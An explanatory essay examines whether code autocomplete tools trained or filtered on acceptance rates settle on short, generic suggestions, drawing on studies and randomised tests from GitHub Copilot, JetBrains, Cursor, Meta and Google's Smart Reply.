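# How autocomplete trained on acceptance can settle on short, generic suggestions

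## How autocomplete is logged, measured and retrained

Autocomplete predicts what a person will write next and shows it at the cursor, usually as grey text that the person can accept by pressing Tab. Email programs offer it for prose, and programmers know it as code completion. In coding tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and the JetBrains editors, a language model now writes the suggestions. A suggestion, also called a completion, can be anything from a single character to a whole function. The companies behind these tools log whether people accept suggestions, and some train the next version of the model on that log.

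Suppose a programmer has typed `def median(values`, the start of a Python function to find the middle value of a list. The tool could suggest the closing bracket alone, or the bracket followed by six lines that do the calculation. The programmer is more likely to accept the bracket alone. It takes no time to read, and it is right whenever the long suggestion is right, because the long one begins with it. It is also right when the six lines handle an empty list in a way the programmer did not want. But accepting it saves no typing, because pressing Tab and typing the bracket each take one keystroke. The six lines might come to 180 characters. A programmer who accepted such suggestions only one time in four would still save an average of 45 characters of typing each time one was shown, minus the effort of reading it.

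In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared some 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. They found no significant difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions. But the suggestions came from different situations, and a model may produce long ones mainly where the code is predictable. The result therefore doesn't show whether developers would be more likely to accept a shorter or a longer suggestion at the same cursor position.

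### From keystroke to file

A suggestion must pass several checks before the programmer sees it. The editor first decides whether to request one, using a trigger that may be a fixed rule (Copilot's rules ruled out a cursor in the middle of a word) or a small classifier that looks at signals like typing speed. If the trigger fires, the editor sends the code around the cursor to the language model, which generates a suggestion. If the programmer has moved on by then, the tool abandons the request. A filter then removes some of the remaining suggestions, such as code that would not compile or suggestions that a second classifier predicts the programmer will reject. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestions that are shown, and may later edit or delete the accepted code.

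Most suggestions fall out along the way. In January 2026 de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, reported that 31% of the generations in JetBrains' editors reach the screen and that users accept 31% of those. Roughly one generation in ten therefore ends up in a file. An older count by GitHub follows suggestions further. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, gave averages for 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks:

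| Stage | Average per user | Share of an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities (the editor judges that a suggestion might fit) | 13,085 | |
| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 14% of opportunities |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 27% of those shown |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% of those accepted |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% of those accepted |

GitHub's 14% is a share of opportunities to make a suggestion, while JetBrains' 31% is a share of finished generations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Accepted Copilot suggestions were about 53 characters long, or roughly one line of code. Ten minutes after accepting them, users had changed more than half of the suggestions, but about three-quarters were still in place with less than a third of their text edited.

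### What the log holds and what it lacks

The simplest log is a list of events. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes four entries for each Copilot event: the time, the action (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt sent to the model, and the suggestion returned. Other companies record more. JetBrains logs 120 signals before generation and a few hundred afterwards, covering the context, the model's run and the suggestion. The log that Jiang and colleagues studied also included the waiting time, the share of the suggestion that the developer took, and any changes made before the next trigger.

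A rejection in such a log is usually inferred, because programmers rarely refuse a suggestion explicitly. They keep typing, and the tool records a rejection. JetBrains counts ignored suggestions as negatives when it trains its classifiers, and separately tracks a cancel rate for explicit dismissals by the Escape key, a mouse click or a cursor movement. Neither measure shows whether the programmer read the suggestion. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tried to infer this from timing. They assumed that any suggestion dismissed within 0.3 seconds had not been read, and on that assumption 8.3% of all suggestions were "blind rejections" when the tool showed them without delay. The study had only nine developers, and its threshold is a guess about their attention based on how quickly they pressed a key.

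An acceptance is also ambiguous. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, built a completion tool with a more detailed log and gave it to 55 students in a programming course. The students pressed Tab on about 35 suggestions each and immediately edited half of them. A log that recorded only Tab presses would have counted twice as many acceptances as there were suggestions left unedited. Some students also typed a suggestion out by hand, which can easily look like ignoring it in an ordinary log. To test whether the students were reading the suggestions, the researchers planted wrong ones, such as a command that lowers a counter when the task was to raise it. Students who pressed Tab more often fell for many more of these (a rank correlation of 0.73). This correlation is partly to be expected, since anyone who accepts most suggestions will accept most of the planted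 ones.

People also accept suggestions in order to read them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing at each moment. Some had accepted first and checked later, because accepted code appears in colour while suggestions are grey, or because the tool was offering a function line by line and they wanted to judge it whole. The log records both kinds of acceptance the same way, but programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

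The same labels give a rough measure of how much the log leaves out. A classifier that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 62% of the time. When Mozannar and colleagues added the programmers' own labels of their state of mind, accuracy rose to 84%. Whether someone accepts a suggestion depends a good deal on what they are doing when it appears, and a model trained on the log cannot separate that effect from the suggestion's quality.

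### Acceptance rate and the retraining loop

The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. For the Copilot users above, it was 504 over 1,872, or 27%. It is easy to compute and changes quickly when a model changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that it tracked users' own sense of their productivity better than measures of survival did. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the goal for the original Copilot was the highest acceptance rate possible. The formula ignores the size of a suggestion, so the bracket and the six lines count as one acceptance each. It also leaves out the moments when the tool could have helped but showed nothing.

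In a retraining loop, a company deploys a model, logs how people use it, trains the next model on those data, deploys that one, and repeats. For Cursor, a code editor, one turn of the loop takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns by reinforcement, which makes suggestions like the accepted ones more likely and suggestions like the rejected ones less likely. Copilot's loop is slower and newer. GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on interaction data from individual subscribers who don't opt out, including the suggestions they accept or modify. It had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and cited higher acceptance rates in several programming languages as the improvement.

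This kind of loop may settle at a fixed point, which is a model that doesn't change when it is retrained on its own data. Suppose that when a fraction x of a model's suggestions are one-liners, retraining on the resulting log produces a model whose fraction is 0.3 + x/2. Starting from 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.6. A model at 0.6 is a fixed point because 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6.

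*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general account of models that change the data they are retrained on. It calls a model performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A stable model may still be a poor one, because another model might produce different data when deployed and do better on those. The performatively optimal model is the one that gets the best result on the data its own deployment produces. Retraining may also never settle on a stable model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) notes that earlier results guarantee a fixed point when the model has little influence on the data, and treats strong influence as the harder case.

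### A wrong target and changed data

Two different things can go wrong here, and they are easy to run together because both can end in short, dull suggestions.

One is that the target is wrong. The programmer wants to save time, and the model learns to win acceptances. Mozannar and colleagues wrote down what the better target would be. The value of showing a suggestion is

time to write the code unaided − [time to check the suggestion + P(accept) × time to edit it + P(reject) × time to write the code after all] − time spent waiting.

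A tool that could compute this would show a suggestion only when the result was positive. The researchers could not compute it because their best predictor of checking time explained 13% of the variance, hardly better than always guessing the median, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They used the probability of acceptance instead because it was the only quantity they could estimate well.

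They then tested what happens if a tool uses this probability to choose between suggestions. They took 164 small programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point. A model trained on Copilot's log then scored how likely each piece was to be accepted. Every piece was correct as far as it went, so the most useful choice was the full solution. When the prompt contained at least one line of code, the highest-scoring piece for over 60 of the problems ended within the first fifth of the solution. For at least 40 problems, it was only the first token, a fragment about the size of a word. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, the preference for short pieces disappeared. The scoring model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may themselves have been short, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a working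 product. The preference for fragments appeared after a single round of fitting the scoring model to acceptances, without any retraining of the language model.

Ziegler and colleagues pointed to a cruder way to raise the acceptance rate. If a tool cut each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, many single acceptances would become two, with few extra rejections. The rate would probably go up, but the programmer would have to press Tab twice for the same code.

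The other fault is that the loop changes the data, which could happen even if the target were perfect. A log that recorded exactly how many seconds each suggestion saved would still cover only the suggestions that the tool had shown. Once a model stops offering six-line functions, the log gains no new evidence about them, and the next model has less data from which to learn to offer them. Accepted suggestions also become part of people's files, so later models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. JetBrains already has the first of these problems with its filters. Its engineers have to switch off the old filter to collect training data for a new one, because labels collected with it on are biased. Switching it off makes the tool noticeably worse for users, so the company can collect only a small training set this way.

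A wrong target and changed data differ in how many rounds of training they need to do harm. A wrong target does harm the first time anyone trains a model on it or ranks suggestions by it, and further training on the same log adds little. Changed data need at least one full turn of the loop, because a model has to be in use before its output can reach its successor, and the effect may take many turns to build up. The two problems also need different remedies. A better measure of value would correct the target but leave the loop as it was. Mixing in reference data, meaning text that does not come from the model's own accepted suggestions, would weaken the loop, but a model trained to win acceptances would still favor short suggestions like the bracket.

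Both faults can occur at once in a working product. A model trained to get its suggestions accepted offers more brackets, so the next log contains many accepted brackets and little that is longer. The model trained on that log then offers brackets even more often. The claim under test is that this process ends at a degenerate fixed point, where people accept suggestions often, but the suggestions vary little and each is of little use to the person who accepts it.

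## Why short suggestions are accepted more often

Acceptance feedback pushes a model towards short suggestions only if people accept them more readily than long ones. The bracket in the `median` example gives a reason to expect that they do, and the same reasoning applies to any prefix (the opening part of a longer suggestion). By this prefix argument, a programmer who accepts whatever is right and rejects whatever is wrong will accept the first line of a five-line suggestion at least as often as the whole suggestion, if both appear at the same place in the same file.

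### One line or five

Suppose each line a model writes is right with probability 0.8, independently of the other lines, and the programmer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. The programmer then accepts a suggestion of n lines with probability 0.8ⁿ, so each such suggestion yields n × 0.8ⁿ accepted lines on average.

| Lines offered | Chance that all are right | Lines delivered on average |
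|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.54 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.64 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.07 |

The chance of acceptance falls with every added line. The amount of code delivered doubles as a suggestion grows from one line to four or five, then drops because a very long suggestion nearly always contains a mistake. A tool tuned for acceptances would offer one line here, while one tuned for delivered code would offer four or five. *R-U-SURE?* (2023) describes a method of the second kind. The method treats several continuations from the language model as guesses at what the programmer wants, and shows the opening part of the suggestion that would be most useful on average across those guesses. A longer opening helps more when it is right and does more harm when it is wrong, so the method weighs the benefit of extending a suggestion against the risk of a mistake.

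The table's comparison is unfair to the one-line tool, though, because that tool can offer the next line straight away. Suppose it offers the same five lines one at a time, and the programmer fixes each wrong line before going on. Each line has a 0.8 chance of being right, so the programmer accepts four on average and types one. With the single block, the programmer gets all five lines about a third of the time and otherwise types all five, for an average of 3.36 typed lines. Short suggestions save more typing in this example, but the programmer has to stop and read five times instead of once.

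Whether the extra stops are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes. Going line by line saves 2.36 lines of typing and adds four stops. If typing a line takes ten seconds, that saves about 24 seconds, so the short suggestions come out ahead if each extra stop adds less than about six seconds beyond the reading time. Six seconds is a long time for a glance at one grey line, so a tool that offers single lines could serve this programmer quite well.

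But the programmer doesn't have to reject a block because one line is wrong. Someone who accepts all five lines and fixes the bad one also types one line on average, and stops only once, so the block is clearly better. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar point when they write that a template to tinker with may be worth as much as a correct but obvious line, or more. The value of a partly right block therefore depends largely on whether programmers edit it or reject it. If the wrong lines deter some programmers from accepting the block, the acceptance rate favours single lines in either case.

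The assumption that each line is right or wrong independently also matters, because lines in real code are often all right or all wrong together. Suppose a model guesses the programmer's plan 70% of the time, and writes every line correctly when it guesses right and none correctly when it guesses wrong. Then one line and five lines both have a 70% chance of being right, and shortening the suggestion only saves reading time. It may even make the suggestion harder to judge. In the study where 21 programmers labelled their own sessions, Mozannar and colleagues show Copilot suggesting a class line by line, with one line calling a method that appears only in a later suggestion. A programmer who sees that line alone cannot tell whether it will work.

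### What an acceptance predictor chooses

The short opening of a suggestion is at least as likely to be right as the full suggestion, but this doesn't show how much a model trained on real acceptances would learn to prefer short suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues reasoned that a system that maximises acceptance would do well to split a good suggestion and offer it line by line, and they designed their experiment with 164 Python problems to test this.

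The problems came from HumanEval, a standard collection whose solutions have a median length of seven lines. Each prompt was the task description, either alone or followed by the first one, two or three lines of the solution. The scoring model received only embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) of the prompt and the suggestion, with no information about the programmer or the session. Given a random accepted suggestion and a random rejected one, it would rank the accepted one higher about 70% of the time.

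With the description alone, the best-scoring piece was about equally likely to end at any token. The scores were therefore not biased toward any length, but this is hardly a success because they didn't favor the full solution.

With code in the prompt, over 60 of the best-scoring pieces ended in the first fifth of the solution, compared with about 33 expected from random choice. But at least 40 of them were only the first token, and the rest of the first fifth contained roughly as many pieces as random choice would put there. The experiment gives good evidence of a bias towards single tokens, but much weaker evidence of a bias towards short, usable pieces such as one complete line.

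The predictor did not always choose the first token, as it would have if it had fully learned that no longer piece of a suggestion can be more likely to be right. Its training data may explain this. Copilot's log records each suggestion only at the length the tool showed, so the model had to score fragments without having seen how programmers respond to shortened versions of the same suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues add that embeddings may have biases that a language model fine-tuned on acceptances might not share.

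However, a fuller predictor in the same paper, which also used the session history and Copilot's confidence in its suggestion, gave some very short suggestions low ratings. When the researchers applied it to the sessions of the 21 programmers, single punctuation marks, such as an opening bracket or a colon, were among the suggestions it rated least likely to be accepted. It also gave low ratings to the endings of half-typed words. The researchers guessed that programmers failed to notice the single characters and were already typing the words.

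The bracket in the `median` example is right more often than the six lines that follow it, but a programmer may well type it before noticing that the tool has offered it. If that is common, acceptance rises as suggestions get shorter, then falls for the very shortest ones. A model trained on acceptance would then settle on something like a phrase or a line rather than a single character.

Later papers have tended to cite the experiment rather than repeat it. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) cite it for the claim that optimising the acceptance rate produces shorter and typically less useful suggestions. The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because no programmer saw the pieces.

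### What happens in working editors

The closest thing to a test on real users appears in Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, published in November 2026. Copilot shows the immediately relevant part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives, then reveals the rest gradually. Microsoft turned this feature off for a random group of users, who then had to wait for the full response, and kept the language model and other settings the same.

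The group without gradual reveal accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions. This was partly because the editor showed them 6.5% fewer, and acceptances per suggestion shown fell by about 4%. The amount of accepted text still in the file was only 1.3% lower after 30 seconds and 2.4% lower after five minutes, with a margin of error of more than five points either way.

Showing the text in pieces led to more acceptances but made no measurable difference to how much of it people kept, which fits the warning from Ziegler and colleagues about cutting suggestions in half. The margin of error still allows for a modest real gain in the amount of text kept. Showing the text in pieces may also work by putting something on the screen before the programmer continues typing, which would help even if nobody preferred short suggestions. Microsoft found no significant change in the average time to display, but a change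 in the slow cases, where this would matter most, may not show up in an average.

Short suggestions are not accepted more often in every product. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta added multi-line suggestions to an internal tool that had offered only single lines. Tens of thousands of engineers used the tool, and they accepted about 29% of each kind. Multi-line suggestions made up 16% of those shown but 42% of the characters accepted, so each accepted one added nearly four times as much text as an accepted single line.

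Multi-line suggestions added more accepted text than they displaced. Before the change, single-line suggestions supplied accepted text equal to 9% of what engineers typed. Afterwards, they supplied 8% and multi-line suggestions another 5%. A better language model later raised the total to 17%. Meta also had to cut the median wait for a multi-line suggestion from 2 seconds to 0.75, because engineers had kept typing before the suggestion could appear.

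Figures from other companies give even less support to the idea that short suggestions are accepted more often. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that Google's engineers accepted 34% of multi-line suggestions and 25% of single-line ones. Suggestions from Lightspeed, which writes instructions for configuring computers, averaged about six lines, and users initially accepted 65.9% of them. The figure is 49.1% under a stricter count meant to account for suggestions that people accept and then delete or heavily rewrite.

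These comparisons are consistent with the prefix argument because they don't hold the cursor position fixed. Meta's tool offered several lines only at selected places, such as after a new function header or at the end of a block, and single lines elsewhere. Its designers chose those places to avoid moving the engineer's existing code, and the next few lines may also be easier to predict there. One engineer complained that the first lines of a suggestion were often good but that it then got "a bit too ambitious". That engineer would presumably have accepted the first lines alone more often.

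Still, the figures show that a company can offer much longer suggestions without lowering its acceptance rate if it chooses carefully where to offer them. Pressure to raise acceptance favors short suggestions at any given cursor position, but it doesn't force suggestions to become short across the whole product.

### The person and the moment

Length may have little influence compared with who the programmer is and what they are doing. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in length between accepted and rejected suggestions, and built a classifier from the features that did differ. It was right 97.3% of the time on the most recent fifth of their log, but always predicting rejection would have scored about 90%, because programmers had rejected about nine in ten of those suggestions. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the classifier was right 92.2%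 of the time.

The classifier's twelve inputs cover the recent history of the developer and the project, plus the version of the editor, but none describes the suggestion on the screen. Two inputs contributed most to its accuracy. Without the editor version, accuracy on the first test fell by 7.4 percentage points, and without the developer's past acceptance rate it fell by 6.5. The editor version probably stands in for the version of the language model, which the company kept confidential.

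Length appears among the twelve inputs as a trait of the developer, measured as the average length of their suggestions over the previous week. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers with a higher average. In their discussion, Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that accepted suggestions are themselves longer, but their test of individual suggestions doesn't support that. The test doesn't rule out an effect of length either. They counted a difference as significant only if it also exceeded a minimum size, so they could have missed a small preference for short suggestions.

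The labels from the 21 programmers show that acceptance varied widely with what they were doing. They accepted a suggestion 80% of the time while checking it, 12% while thinking about what to write next, and 7% while writing new code. Adding such labels made Mozannar and colleagues' predictions much more accurate than using the log alone, in a test only on programmers whose data the classifier had not trained on.

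That improvement probably overstates the effect, because some of the labels nearly imply acceptance or rejection. One means accepting a suggestion with a plan to check it later. Another covers people who kept writing their own code while the suggestion was on screen, which is usually logged as a rejection. Programmers' activity just before the suggestion appeared is a fairer guide. They accepted 58% of suggestions after waiting for one, 31% after writing new code and 17% after editing code they had written themselves. These differences are smaller but still large, though some groups contain few cases.

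If tools tend to offer long suggestions when programmers have paused and short ones while they are typing, acceptance rates in the log will reflect both length and timing. Short suggestions could then be more likely to be accepted at any given moment, even if long and short ones have equal acceptance rates overall, as they did at Meta. A model trained on the log might therefore learn to suggest whatever kind of text people usually see when they are inclined to accept.

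### Why generic text does well too

A suggestion is generic if it would fit many different situations. Like a short opening, it can be right whichever of several things the person wants to write. Suppose a programmer is writing code to handle a failed download. The next step might be to try again, give up or switch to another server, and the model can't predict which. But if nine in ten programmers print the error message first, whatever they do afterwards, a line that prints it will be right 90% of the time. A line that retries the download will be right only when the programmer intended to retry. The generic line is therefore the safer suggestion, even though it is the one the programmer needs least help writing.

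A model can learn to favour short, generic text without any data on acceptances. Google found this with Smart Reply, a feature that offered three short replies to an email so that people could answer on a phone with one tap. In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) describe a neural network trained on emails and the replies people had written to them. It was trained to make those replies as probable as possible, with no reward for getting people to tap on a suggestion.

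The network produced generic replies anyway. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype proposed "I love you" in response to seemingly anything. Replies such as "Thanks" and "Sounds good" are very common in email, so the network defaulted to them when its confidence was low. It also strongly favoured positive replies, so Google's engineers added a rule that put a refusal among the three options when the network's top choices contained none. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (2019) reports the same tendency towards generic replies in networks of this type.

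Ranking by probability can also favour short text. The network computes a reply's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so each additional word lowers the total. A four-word reply whose words each have a probability of 0.5 scores about 6%. A ten-word reply whose words each have a probability of 0.7 scores about 3%, so it ranks lower even though each of its words is more probable.

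To counter this, Google penalised replies that suit a broad range of messages. The adjustment compares how probable a reply is for a particular message with how probable it is across all email. If "Thanks" has a probability of 10% for this message and 8% across all email, it scores low for fitting this message. "I can do Tuesday" might have a probability of only 3% here, but if it is a hundred times rarer elsewhere, it is clearly an answer to what the sender asked. In Google's example, a message asking whether someone can join a meeting, the adjustment removed a bare "Yes!" from the ten best replies.

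A code model trained only to predict what people write next will also produce generic suggestions, especially when it is uncertain, so their presence doesn't show that training on acceptances caused them. To show that, someone would need to compare the same model before and after training on acceptances and find that the share of generic suggestions went up.

Acceptance feedback would add nothing if people accepted a suggestion only when it matched exactly what they were about to type. The chance of acceptance would then equal the chance that their next text begins with the suggestion, which a good language model already estimates. The feedback has an effect of its own when people also accept text they would not have written because it is close enough, as generic text often is, and takes no effort to accept.

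Acceptance can also favor variety. When Google switched off the Smart Reply component that kept the three replies different in meaning, people tapped on suggestions about 7.5% less often. Three versions of "I'll be there" are little use to someone who can't come. Code completion has much less of this protection against sameness, because the editor normally shows one suggestion at a time. Copilot let programmers browse alternatives, but they did so for fewer than 1% of suggestions in the log that Mozannar and colleagues studied.

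## Raising the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate without changing its suggestions, by hiding the ones that people would probably reject. Suppose it shows 100 suggestions and people accept 27. A filter then hides 40 of them, including 2 that people would have accepted. People accept 25 of the remaining 60, so the rate rises from 27% to 42%. Whether they are better off depends on how much the 2 lost suggestions would have helped and how much trouble the other 38 would have caused.

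### When a suggestion is worth showing

Mozannar and colleagues derived a rule for this from their formula for the value of a suggestion. They assumed that the programmer either accepts or rejects it, that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code, and that a rejected suggestion neither helps nor hinders the writing that follows. The value then simplifies to

P(accept) × (writing time − editing time) − checking time − waiting time,

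so the tool should show the suggestion only if

P(accept) > (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance).

The fraction divides the time a programmer loses to each suggestion shown, whether or not they accept it, by the time an accepted suggestion saves. The delay before a suggestion appears counts only if the programmer has stopped to wait for it.

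The six lines that complete the `median` function might take 60 seconds to write, 10 seconds to edit after accepting and 6 seconds to check, with a one-second wait. Showing them uses 7 seconds and accepting them saves 50, so the threshold is 7/50, or 14%. If the chance of acceptance is one in four, showing them saves 5.5 seconds on average. The closing bracket takes perhaps 0.2 seconds to type and 0.3 seconds to notice and check. Its threshold is 150%, which no probability can reach, so the tool should never show it.

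The third assumption matters a good deal because a rejected suggestion can still be useful. If reading six wrong lines reminds the programmer to sort the list first, saving five seconds of writing, the threshold for showing them falls from 14% to about 4%.

Since nobody can yet predict these times well for individual suggestions, tools in use have compared the chance of acceptance with a fixed threshold. Jackson and colleagues describe a filter that the programmer Parth Thakkar found in Copilot in 2022. It computed a score, probably an estimate of the chance of acceptance, from eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%.

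For Cursor, Jackson and colleagues built the threshold into the model's training instead. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its average reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its reward by making suggestions only when p is above 0.25. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed.

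A fixed threshold can hide useful suggestions and show useless ones. With a 25% cut-off, a tool would hide the six lines if they had a 20% chance of acceptance, although showing them would save three seconds on average. It would show the bracket at 95%, although that saves no time. Both mistakes raise the acceptance rate and add to the preference for short prefixes. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size, which could correct some of this.

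### A filter tested on old records

Mozannar and colleagues tried out a filter on two weeks of Copilot records from 535 Python programmers at Microsoft, covering 168,807 suggestions. They trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on 20%. The filter works in two stages. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, a first model looks at the code and the recent session. If its prediction is certain enough, as it might be when the programmer has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, the filter uses that prediction alone to decide whether to show a suggestion. Otherwise, Copilot generates the suggestion and a second model decides whether to show it.

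At a cautious setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot could have skipped generating about half of the hidden suggestions. At a less cautious setting that wasn't designed to reduce generation, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

The paper reports that the bolder setting would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but its figures give about 38%. Out of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 accepted ones (8.7% of 52.9). That leaves 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions, or 38%. The paper's formula reduces the 22.5 acceptances by 4.6% instead of subtracting 4.6. Even a filter that hid 52.9 suggestions without hiding any accepted ones would have reached only 47.8%.

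Because of the error, the formula also greatly understates the loss of accepted suggestions. Losing 4.6 acceptances out of 22.5 means losing a fifth of them. The cautious setting looks better. It would have raised the acceptance rate by 5.8 percentage points, rather than the 7.2 in the paper, and programmers would have lost 6% of the suggestions they accepted.

A programmer could still save time overall despite losing a fifth of acceptances. Using the times from the six-line example, hiding 52.9 suggestions saves about 370 seconds of checking and waiting, while losing 4.6 acceptances adds 230 seconds. But if checking took only three seconds and there was no wait, hiding them would save only about 160 seconds, and the programmer would lose time overall. Mozannar and colleagues expected their 45.6% to be an overestimate and called for a user study, warning that acceptance rate could stop being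 a good measure once it became a target. They also recommended a keyboard shortcut for showing hidden suggestions.

This kind of filter may itself select suggestions by length. The predictor relied most on Copilot's confidence in the suggestion and the suggestion's length. A model using only those two features ranked a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one 71% of the time, compared with 78% for a model using the full set. The predictor rated single punctuation marks among the suggestions least likely to be accepted, so the filter probably hides many of the very shortest ones. The paper doesn't report whether the filter also tends to hide long suggestions.

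### Filters in working editors

A test on old records also assumes that people would have behaved the same way with half the suggestions missing. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tried a filter on developers at work. It ran before the language model and used only the developer's behaviour, such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances. Before the filter was introduced, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). The filter then blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the other 1,422 (34.2%).

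The filter can't account for all of that rise. If developers had wanted suggestions as often as before, and the filter had blocked only requests that would have ended in rejection, the acceptance rate for shown suggestions would have reached only about 28%. Developers in fact accepted suggestions on 22% of all requests, including blocked ones, up from 18%. Perhaps fewer interruptions made them more receptive. But only nine developers used the tool regularly, and the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. Most of them had never used an AI plug-in in their editor before, so they may have accepted more suggestions because they had got used to the tool.

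In January 2026, de Moor and colleagues reported four randomised tests run by JetBrains. Three, each in a different programming language, compared users with and without a classifier that filters finished suggestions. The fourth tested the trigger for requesting suggestions, and both of its groups already had the filter. The main outcome was the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all characters written that were inserted by completion.

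| Test | Users in the two groups | Acceptance rate | Explicit cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (not significant) |
| Filter, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5% (not significant) | −14.0% (not significant) |
| Filter, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0% (not significant) | −13.9% (not significant) |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

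These are relative changes, so a 10% fall would take a ratio of 30% down to 27%. None of the three falls in the filter tests is statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that a real 10% fall could easily go undetected. All three changes were falls of about the same size. De Moor and colleagues treat them as real, in line with their offline tests, and that seems the more sensible reading. The filter group also had some fixed rules, such as hiding code that would not compile, so the classifier may not account for all of the increase in acceptance rates.

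JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) had described the effect more favourably the year before. It reported that in tests on preview versions of the company's editors, a filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the ratio of completed code held steady. It gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The filter may have done better in those tests, or "steady" may have meant that any fall was too small to be significant. That filter was trained on more than bare acceptance, because an accepted suggestion counted for less the more the user later changed it.

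The trigger test was more than ten times the size of any of the filter tests, and its 2.4% fall in the ratio of completed code is not marked as non-significant. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, but users hardly got more help. The clearer benefit went to JetBrains, whose servers generated 13.8% fewer suggestions per user. The company had expected a larger reduction because the trigger blocked around 20% of requests. The gap implies that the number of requests rose by about 8%. De Moor and colleagues attribute this to users changing how they worked with completion, which created more opportunities for it, and a replay of old records would not show that change.

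### What release figures can show

GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 releases of next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes both new code and changes to existing code near the cursor. Each row compares a new release with the version then in use, in a randomised test. The last column multiplies the first two changes to estimate the number of accepted suggestions, assuming both groups gave Copilot the same number of opportunities to make suggestions.

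| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | about +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | about −4.5% |

The April release showed more suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them, which a filter alone could not achieve. The model must have improved, or at least got faster. In the other two releases, the acceptance rate rose more, but the number of accepted suggestions did not rise. GitHub had made the May model make suggestions less often after developers complained of too many, and it trained its later models using a separate model to judge quality, rather than on acceptances.

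The November figures are compatible with a gain or a loss for the programmer. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and people accepted 20. Over the same period, the new model would show 75.5 and people would accept 19.1. That is 24.5 fewer suggestions to read and 0.9 fewer acceptances. If each suggestion takes two seconds of attention, the programmer saves 49 seconds. If each lost acceptance would have saved 10 seconds of work, the programmer loses 9 of those seconds and still saves 40 overall. If the lost acceptances were whole functions that would each have saved a minute, the programmer loses 54 seconds and ends up 5 seconds worse off.

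Fewer interruptions are a real gain, and the fall in the hide rate suggests that developers noticed. If GitHub counted hides as a share of the suggestions shown, developers hid about 44% fewer suggestions in total under the November release. But a tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing nothing in hard cases, where suggestions often fail but save the most time when they succeed. GitHub's figures can't rule this out because they don't include the size of suggestions or how much of the text people kept. The release also shortened the model's responses, which could mean smaller edits or just a more compact format.

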